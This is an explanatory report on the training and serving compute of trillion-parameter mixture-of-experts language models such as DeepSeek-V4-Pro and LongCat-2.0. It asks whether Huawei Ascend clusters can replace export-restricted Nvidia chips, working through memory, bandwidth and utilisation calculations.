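# Computing power for trillion-parameter AI models, and whether Chinese chips can replace restricted American ones

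## What are a trillion-parameter model, an accelerator and a substitute?

The largest language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now contain more than a trillion adjustable numbers. Training such a model, or running it for millions of users, takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a cluster. The best-known of these chips come from the American company Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. Chinese companies are now building clusters from domestic chips, especially those from the electronics company Huawei. Whether these clusters can replace the restricted hardware depends on what counts as a replacement, what the models require, what the chips can do and how many of them China can make.

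### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gives the example of a model that may split "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". The model writes by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. To make each prediction, it combines numbers that represent the text with its own numbers, called parameters, by multiplying and adding. One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

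Training sets the parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text while software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for its largest recent model. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for its users. In the first stage of serving, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer token by token.

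A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a dense model with 175 billion parameters, and one twice the size would need about twice the arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be made larger without a proportional increase in arithmetic. A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which relates a token to the earlier ones, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. An MoE model replaces that feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token. The model then runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

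A model therefore has two sizes: its total parameters, and its active parameters, the part it uses for any one token. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, relates them by an approximation:

active ≈ dense + (k ÷ N) × routed + shared

N is the number of experts the router can choose from in each layer, and k is the number it picks. "Routed" means the parameters in all those experts, "shared" means those in the experts that every token uses, and "dense" means those in the attention blocks and other common parts.

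Nearly all of the 1.6 trillion parameters in DeepSeek's V4-Pro model are in its routed experts. According to DeepSeek's published dimensions, the model has 61 layers, each with one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and the router picks six of the routed experts for each token. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters, so the routed experts across all layers have 1.55 trillion. The six chosen in each layer contribute only 24 billion active parameters, and the shared experts add another 4 billion. The attention blocks and other common parts supply the remaining 21 billion or so of the 49 billion active parameters DeepSeek reports. *LongCat-2.0*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has almost the same proportions, with 1.6 trillion total and about 48 billion active parameters. LongCat-2.0 has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3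 but little more than a quarter as many active ones, and the arithmetic per token shrinks roughly in proportion to the active parameters.

The saving applies to arithmetic, not memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that all the experts must stay loaded because the next token may need any of them. No single chip can hold them all, so tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Trillion-parameter MoE models therefore need less arithmetic than their size suggests, but they still need a lot of memory and network capacity.

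### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip for AI arithmetic. It performs thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor performs a few. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs are all accelerators. In the industry, "chip" usually means a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies.

The logic die does the calculating. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it contains, how fast they run and how steadily data reaches them. The largest practical die is about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, so designers now join several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies. Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 square millimetres each. The manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit into each square millimetre. Processes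 are named in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a denser chip.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies, sits beside the logic dies. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose thousands of short copper paths carry data between them. The memory has a capacity, measured in gigabytes, and a bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver each second. The 950DT, the version of Huawei's chip with the faster memory, holds 144 gigabytes and delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip.

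Links connect the chip to other chips, and they are much slower than its own memory. In Nvidia's current 72-chip rack, each B300 can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the other chips in the rack and only 0.1 to chips outside it. Speed falls by a factor of about nine from the chip's memory to the links within the rack, and again from those to the links outside it. Much of the engineering of AI clusters is aimed at keeping data off the slower links.

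The number format sets how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number, commonly 16, 8 or 4. Fewer bits make the numbers less precise, but they take less memory and the chip can process them faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The Ascend 950 fits this rule, with a peak of 1 petaFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) at 8 bits and 2 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits. The format also determines how many chips are needed just to hold a model in memory. At 16 bits, 1.6 trillion parameters occupy 3.2 terabytes, which requires 23 Ascend 950DT chips. At 8 bits they require 12 chips, and at 4 bits they require 6.

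Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory but does not always speed up computation. DeepSeek stores the routed experts of its V4 models in 4 bits, but its researchers report that existing hardware has the same peak speed when multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers as when multiplying two 8-bit numbers. Peak speeds for two chips are comparable only in the same number format, because comparing one chip's 4-bit speed with another's 8-bit speed overstates the first chip's relative speed by about a factor of two.

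Several companies and one government office recur in any account of who can obtain this hardware:

- Nvidia designs accelerators and leaves their manufacture to others; by late 2025 it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and two thirds of the computing capacity in use.
- Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, to the designs of Nvidia, Google and others.
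- SMIC is China's leading foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs, and Huawei's fabrication partner.
- SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's HBM, while CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to produce it in volume.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the American export controls.

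### Peak speed and useful speed

A chip's advertised peak is the number of operations it would perform if every arithmetic unit worked all the time. Real work falls short of it, often because data arrives too slowly. Patel and Singh use a standard tool, the roofline model, to show by how much:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak) and (memory bandwidth × intensity)

Intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Dividing a chip's peak operations per second by its memory bandwidth gives the lowest intensity that keeps its arithmetic units fully busy. For the 950DT at 8 bits, that is 1,000 trillion operations per second divided by 4 trillion bytes per second, or 250 operations per byte.

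Prefill can pass this mark because the chip uses each parameter it fetches for many prompt tokens at once. Decode for a single user falls far below it, because the chip performs only one multiplication and one addition with each one-byte parameter it fetches. At two operations per byte, the 950DT can do at most 8 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of its peak. A chip with twice the peak and the same memory would write the answer no faster. Operators partly solve the problem by serving many users together, so that the chip performs more operations with each parameter it fetches.

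Training resembles prefill in this respect, and the network matters more. Epoch AI observes that the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale arithmetic units stand idle while data travels between them. Engineers measure the overall loss with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak that goes into the model's own calculations. They multiply the tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations the model needs per token, and divide by the peak. Suppose 10,000 chips have a peak of 1 petaFLOP/s each, and the model's calculations amount to 4,000 petaFLOP/s:

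MFU = 4,000 ÷ (10,000 × 1) = 40%

Waiting, breakdowns and repeated calculations all lower MFU. A higher peak in the denominator also lowers it, and the peak depends on the number format, so an MFU is hard to interpret unless its source states the format.

To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the peak arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H100 reaches about 2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, so for the Ascend 950:

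1 petaFLOP/s ÷ 2 petaFLOP/s = 0.5 H100-equivalents

The unit has two versions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares peak 8-bit operations. Its report on Huawei uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from the US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. The choice makes no difference for a chip like the Ascend 950, whose speed exactly doubles when the bit length halves. But a chip with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic scores higher on TPP if the analyst uses its 4-bit peak.

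The H100-equivalent is useful for counting chips but predicts performance poorly, because it leaves out memory, network and software. Huawei sells a second version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, with the same logic dies as the 950DT but cheaper memory. Both count as half an H100, although the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second against the 950DT's 4, a large handicap in decode. The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as the H100, so it could perform closer to a whole H100 than to half of one when memory is the limit. But Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and expects Ascend chips to fall further behind in use than their H100-equivalents suggest.

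Omitting memory and communication between chips changes estimates of how fast the world's AI capacity is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI used an index that includes both and found that capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

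People who disagree about whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's are often answering different questions.

In one sense, Chinese chips are a substitute if a cluster built from them can finish the job at all, and a single well-documented success is enough to establish that. The job has to be specified because a company can use different hardware for pretraining, post-training and serving. A model that runs on Ascend chips today may have been trained on an Nvidia cluster.

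Parity is a stricter test than completion, because it requires the domestic cluster to do the work at similar cost, in similar time and with similar amounts of electricity. Two chips rated at 0.5 H100-equivalents each match one H100 on paper, but they need more links and have more parts that can fail. A cluster can also reach parity on one task but not another. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has no authoritative price yet, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT would then be poor value for training and perhaps fair value for decode, before accounting for software.

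Substitution also depends on whether there are enough domestic chips for a whole industry. One company may complete a training run on 50,000 of them while its competitors find none to buy. Poor performance makes any shortage worse, because more chips are needed for the same work. If an H100 cluster runs at 40% MFU, and a domestic cluster runs at 30% with chips rated at 0.5 H100-equivalents each, then replacing 100,000 H100s takes about 267,000 domestic chips. That figure is 100,000 × (1 ÷ 0.5) × (40 ÷ 30). The utilisation figures are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any pair of clusters.

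It is also unclear whether a Chinese-designed chip counts as domestic if its parts are made abroad. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A cluster of these chips can show that Huawei's design and software work, but it is weak evidence that China could make the chips for the next cluster in its own factories.

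## How much computing does training a trillion-parameter model take?

Engineers estimate the arithmetic in a training run from the model's active parameter count and the number of tokens it trains on. The estimate is good enough for planning a cluster, but it omits some of the computation and does not cover memory.

### Six operations per parameter per token

For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction. In this forward pass, it uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters performs about 2N operations.

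The software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers, from the last to the first, to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a table of parameters W to get its output, y = Wx. From the layer above, the software already has g, a list of numbers showing how the error depends on each output. It now calculates two things:

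- the gradient, g × xᵀ, which shows how the error depends on each parameter in W
- the signal for the layer below, Wᵀ × g, which shows how the error depends on each input

Each calculation takes about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in the table, which makes 2N operations across the whole model. The two together come to 4N, and the forward pass brings the total to 6N per token. For D tokens of training text:

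C ≈ 6 × N × D

The software also has to change the parameters, but it does so only once per batch of many tokens, which adds almost nothing.

In an MoE model, the experts that the router does not pick for a token need no arithmetic in the forward or backward pass. Putting LongCat-2.0's total parameters into the formula, instead of those active per token, would therefore overstate its training compute by a factor of about 33.

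### A worked run

LongCat-2.0 has about 48 billion active parameters, and Meituan gives its training text as more than 35 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is ten trillion trillion operations. To turn it into chips and days, one needs a peak speed and a utilisation. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 30% MFU:

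989 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 390,000 chip-days

A cluster of 50,000 H100s would finish in about eight days. Huawei's Ascend 910C peaks at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If Huawei clusters reached the same utilisation, the job would take about 520,000 chip-days, or ten days on 50,000 chips.

No chip reaches its peak speed even on the easiest work, so 30% is not as low as it may look. Blablová and Rahman cite benchmarks in which H100s reached 70 to 75% of their 16-bit peak on plain matrix multiplication, which involves no waiting on a network. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 provides a check from a real training run. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic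 speed but slower links. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the same average is only about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Meituan reports that pretraining LongCat-2.0 took "millions of accelerator-days", at least five times the 390,000 calculated above. At two million accelerator-days or more, each chip would have averaged at most about 58 trillion useful operations per second, or 6% of an H100's peak. Meituan did not train on Nvidia chips, so slower chips could explain part of the gap. Lower utilisation and work that the formula omits could also contribute, but the total alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed. The eight-day estimate is for a well-run H100 cluster, and a real run on other hardware can take several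 times as many chip-days.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only multiplications by parameters. Attention also multiplies the numbers for one token by those for another, and this work grows with the length of the text. In a model with V4-Pro's 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per token, but with ordinary attention, each layer performs about 4 × 7,168 operations for each earlier token, half to compare the two tokens and half to mix in the earlier token's content. Over 61 layers, that is about 1.75 million operations for each earlier token, while the parameters take 98 billion operations per token in the forward pass. In a text of 8,000 tokens, the average token has 4,000 others before it, and attention adds about 7% to the arithmetic. At 112,000 tokens it doubles the total, and at a million tokens attention takes about nine times as many operations as the parameters do.

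DeepSeek and Meituan avoid most of this computation through sparse attention, in which a small component called the indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter and the model ignores the rest. The indexer still scores the earlier tokens, so part of the computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on hundreds of billions of tokens from million-token texts. With ordinary attention and the dimensions above, 300 billion such tokens would make up less than 1% of the training text but add about 8% to the run's arithmetic, a modest correction to the estimate for pretraining as a whole.

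Sparse attention can take up a larger share of training time than of operations. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute continued the training of V4-Pro on Huawei chips. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the chips' calculation time, more than all the large matrix multiplications together, because during this step the chips were mostly moving data while their arithmetic units sat idle.

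Recomputation requires a larger correction. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. These take up a lot of memory, so many engineers discard most of them and calculate them again when the backward pass reaches the relevant layer. If they repeat the entire forward pass, the chips perform 8ND operations instead of 6ND, a third more. MFU excludes the repeated work, so a cluster whose arithmetic units run at 40% of peak would then have an MFU of 30%.

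Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model writes answers and software adjusts it according to their scores, does not fit the formula. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes another 6N. If a model of LongCat-2.0's size writes a trillion tokens and learns from all of them, the total is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the pretraining run. But the model writes its answers in decode, where the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. If the chips run at 3% of their peak during writing and 30% during learning, reinforcement learning takes 12% as much chip time as the pretraining run. If the software discards most of the answers and trains the model only on the rest, writing takes a still larger share of the chip time.

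According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so an estimate of pretraining compute was close to the total. Epoch AI considers this approximation increasingly unreliable because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on text generated by other models.

### Memory sets the smallest possible cluster

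Arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but training memory depends on the total. Every expert learns from some of the tokens, so the cluster has to keep the training data for every parameter at hand. In the common arrangement with 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

| What the cluster stores | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The parameter itself, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
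| A more precise copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients, in 32 bits each | 8 |

The last two entries belong to the optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far to move each parameter. It needs the precise copy because a single adjustment is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. For 1.6 trillion parameters:

1.6 × 10¹² × 16 bytes = 25.6 terabytes

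25.6 terabytes ÷ 128 gigabytes = 200 chips

Holding LongCat-2.0 in memory during training takes at least 320 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 178 of Huawei's 950DTs. That is about eight times as many chips as it takes just to store the model at 16 bits. A dense model with 48 billion parameters would need about the same arithmetic per token as LongCat-2.0, but the data it must keep in memory during training would fit on six of Huawei's older Ascend 910Cs, which have 128 gigabytes each.

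An optimiser that keeps one running average instead of two needs 12 bytes per parameter rather than 16, which lowers the minimum to 150 chips. Engineers can also store the averages with fewer bits, though this can make the training run less stable.

None of these figures includes activations. Even with recomputation, the cluster normally keeps the input to each layer. With 61 layers and 7,168 16-bit numbers per token in each, that is about 0.87 megabytes per token. One text of a million tokens therefore fills the memory of about seven 910Cs, not counting anything calculated inside the layers. A cluster works on many texts at once and needs memory for all of them.

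Two hundred chips could hold the model, but they would need more than five years to complete the 390,000 chip-days of training. To finish in weeks, a laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips. It can divide them into groups that each hold a full copy of the model and process different text, and the groups combine their gradients after every batch. Memory therefore determines how many chips must be closely linked to run one copy, while the amount of computation and the deadline determine the number of groups. If each chip has less memory, each group needs more chips, and more of the traffic has to cross the links between them.

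### How large the leading runs are

By the same formula, pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times as much as V3 and almost the same as LongCat-2.0. These estimates are fairly firm because the developers published both inputs. American laboratories publish neither for their leading models, so outsiders have to infer the totals.

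Epoch AI keeps the most widely used set of such inferences. The research publisher Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that Epoch AI's highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). That is more than ninety times the compute used in the LongCat-2.0 run. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Since 2010 the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, though not smoothly. OpenAI used to increase training compute roughly a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception.

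Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains how Epoch AI estimates training compute. Where possible, Epoch calculates the number of operations from a model's size and data, as above. Otherwise it works from the hardware and length of the run, the cost, or the model's benchmark scores. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for its best-supported estimates, a factor of 10 for the next grade, and a factor of 31 for speculative ones. A factor of 10 either way around the figure for GPT-6 Astra would give a range from just under 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁸ operations. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of these are the newest leading models.

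*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published in December, states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many took "considerably less". backslashN (2026), who quotes the statement in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic clarified that the total includes post-training. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Kaplan's article also includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well each model predicts text before post-training.

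Vladimir Nesov, one such outsider who had published detailed guesses about model sizes, cut one of his estimates to about a quarter in a reply to backslashN. He had estimated that pretraining Claude Opus 4, a series of models that Anthropic sold below its largest ones, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, and 6ND gives the same total. He now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each are more likely, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These modest changes have a large effect because the number of parameters enters the formula twice when the tokens are set in proportion to it. He also now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts operations the same way whatever the number format, so the same total can take very different amounts of chip time.

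The table gives each run's size and what it would take on H100s at 30% MFU. Using the same assumptions for every run makes them comparable, but the laboratories may have used other chips or had a different MFU.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 130,000 | 6ND, pretraining only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 380,000 | 6ND, pretraining only |
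| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 390,000 | 6ND, pretraining only |
| Claude Opus 4 series | about 7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 million | Nesov's revised guess, in reply to backslashN |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 3.9 million | Anthropic's statement, with post-training |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 37 million | Epoch AI's estimate, from Our World in Data |

Anthropic's statement and Epoch AI's estimates can both be right. Epoch AI's highest figures are for other companies, and "most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although McCandlish concedes the company cannot see their data. Still, the disclosure is a reason to treat the high estimates with caution, especially any based on benchmark scores, because a laboratory with better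 training methods will appear to have used more compute than it did.

The gap between the Chinese models and GPT-6 Astra is large under most assumptions, and total parameters do not explain it. A model can pass a trillion parameters on 10²⁵ FLOP if it activates only 3% of them per token. If Nesov is right, Claude Opus 4 activates about nine times as many parameters as LongCat-2.0, so it needs far more arithmetic for every token it reads. Training a trillion-parameter model is therefore easier for Chinese chips than supporting the largest American runs. Eight days on 50,000 H100s would be enough to train a trillion-parameter model, while matching the estimate for GPT-6 Astra in three months would take about 410,000 H100s.

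### The final run is a small part of the bill

All these figures describe the run that produced a finished model. Before that run, a laboratory trains many smaller models to test its data and design. Epoch AI calls the tests that prepare for a particular large run "derisking runs" and leaves them out when it calculates the cost of a released model. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data (training text written by models) and other research. The share could be quite different at other companies or in other years.

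Anthropic's spending also suggests that a single large training run takes a small share of a developer's computing budget. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% MFU costs about $190 million, or 2% of that quarter's spending. Several such runs would still leave most of the research budget for other work.

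Interruptions account for some of the rest. If a cluster of 50,000 chips stops for two hours, the laboratory loses more than 4,000 chip-days, about 1% of the example run. The loss can be much larger if a run goes wrong, because the engineers may have to return to an earlier saved version and repeat days of training. Meituan reports no such rollbacks for LongCat-2.0, but a laboratory cannot count on avoiding them when deciding how many chips to reserve.

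Generating synthetic data takes computing that is not counted in the training run that uses the data. A model with 48 billion active parameters performs about 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, or 1% of the worked run. If its developers keep one token in ten, a trillion usable tokens require ten times as many operations, and a larger model would require still more. As with reinforcement learning, decode is slow, so generating the data takes more chip time than the number of operations suggests.

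Laboratories use reinforcement learning because it can greatly improve a model without more pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scores 149, while GPT-4.5 scores only 137 despite its lower loss. The scores do not measure how much compute the reinforcement learning took, but they show that the size of the pretraining run is a poor guide to what a laboratory has to do to compete.

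The boundary between one training run and the next can be unclear. Nesov interprets the loss curves as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing models and release the results under new version numbers. The compute total for such a model could include all its training since the beginning or only the latest addition, and the first figure might be several times the second.

Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, because training methods are improving so fast. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A limit on chips can therefore hold a laboratory back even if it never prevents a final training run.

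Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains one model of LongCat-2.0's size each year and, following OpenAI's ratio, the final run takes 10% of its research computing. It would need roughly 3.9 million H100 chip-days a year, or about 11,000 H100s running all year at 30% MFU, not counting the computing needed to serve customers. At the same ratio, a model on the scale estimated for GPT-6 Astra would require about a million H100s. A laboratory that follows others may need less. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from the leaders can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

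## What does it take to serve a trillion-parameter model to users?

A laboratory trains a model once but serves it for as long as people use it. Each request has two stages with different hardware needs. Processor speed usually limits prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, when it generates the response.

### One request, step by step

This example uses a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,024, lengths common in public benchmarks. The model has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 48 billion active ones, like LongCat-2.0. Each parameter takes up 8 bits, or one byte. Each token uses one in 64 of the routed experts, as in DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

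In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt one layer at a time. At two operations per active parameter for each token, this takes 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 0.8 seconds on one Ascend 950DT at peak speed. Each expert receives 128 of the prompt's tokens on average, so the chip performs 256 operations for every byte of expert parameters it reads. That is just above the 250 that the 950DT needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. With shorter prompts, operators can reach the same level by running several together.

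For every token, each attention block also calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the block processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys to find out which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses the values of those tokens. Keys and values do not change once calculated, so the software stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

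Prefill produces the first token of the answer, and decode then runs through all the layers once for each later token. Generating the whole answer takes only an eighth as much arithmetic as processing the prompt. But with a single user, the chips read 48 gigabytes of active parameters on every pass, plus the growing cache. The parameter reads alone total about 49 terabytes for the answer.

### What has to fit in memory

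At 8 bits, the model's 1.6 terabytes of parameters take 12 Ascend 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so six are enough:

1,600 ÷ 288 = 5.6

Either group has 1,728 gigabytes in all, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the caches of everyone the group is serving.

How far that goes depends on the attention design. Patel and Singh give the size of an ordinary cache as:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

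The 2 stands for the key and the value, and heads are attention calculations that run side by side. In GPT-3 this comes to about 4.7 megabytes per token, so 128 gigabytes would hold a single text of 27,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the cache would take 618 gigabytes, more than the 350 gigabytes the model itself takes. Later designs store much less. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, groups of heads share their keys and values, which reduces the cache for 128,000 tokens to 43 gigabytes.

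DeepSeek's V4 models also merge neighbouring tokens. Some layers keep one cache entry for every four tokens and others one for every 128. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the saving at 50-fold for a text of a million tokens but does not name the design used for comparison.

Such a cache makes a fairly small installation practical. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, describes running the model on eight GB200 chips with texts of up to a million tokens, storing the experts at 4-bit precision and the cache at 8-bit. The parameters then take about 800 gigabytes, according to *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the public InferenceX benchmarks. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each would have about 700 gigabytes left over.

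### The speed limit for one user

Dividing memory bandwidth by the 48 gigabytes of active parameters gives the most tokens per second that a lone user could receive:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 33 tokens per second |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 83 tokens per second |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 TB/s | 167 tokens per second |

These ceilings apply when each chip holds a few of the layers and passes the token to the next chip, because only one chip reads at a time. If engineers split every layer across the group, the chips read in parallel and their bandwidths add up. A group of twelve 950DTs and a group of six B300s then each have a combined 48 terabytes per second and a ceiling of 1,000 tokens per second.

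Real systems fall far short of such figures. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second for GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight Nvidia B200s. With conventional software and an 8,000-token prompt, the fastest result on any Nvidia system was 181 tokens per second. Most of the gap comes from fixed delays. For each token, the software starts thousands of small programs one after another, and the chips must wait for one another between steps. Memory delivers more data per second with each generation, but the delay before it starts delivering has not shortened. TileRT, a program that compiles all of decode into one continuous run, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, but it can serve only one request at a time.

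### Serving many users at once

When operators serve users in batches, the chips generate one token for each user in every round. With a dense model, the chips read the same amount of parameter data per round whether they serve one user or 64.

With an MoE model, different users' tokens call on different experts. If the router spreads its choices evenly, the share of experts that a batch of B tokens needs is:

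1 − (1 − 1/64)ᴮ

The model in the example has about 1,550 gigabytes of routed experts and 24 gigabytes of other parameters that every token uses. On a group of chips with 48 terabytes per second, ignoring the cache and all other delays, this gives:

| Users at once | Parameters read per round | Read per token | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 GB | 48 GB | 1,000 | 1,000 |
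| 8 | 207 GB | 26 GB | 230 | 1,900 |
| 64 | 1,010 GB | 16 GB | 48 | 3,000 |
| 256 | 1,550 GB | 6 GB | 31 | 7,900 |
| 1,024 | 1,570 GB | 1.5 GB | 30 | 31,000 |

Going from one user to 64 only triples the output, because almost every added user makes the chips read more experts. By 256 users the chips are reading nearly the whole model, so further users add hardly any reading. An MoE model is therefore cheap to serve only when many people use it at once. Someone who runs a private copy for a few dozen people gets little of the benefit.

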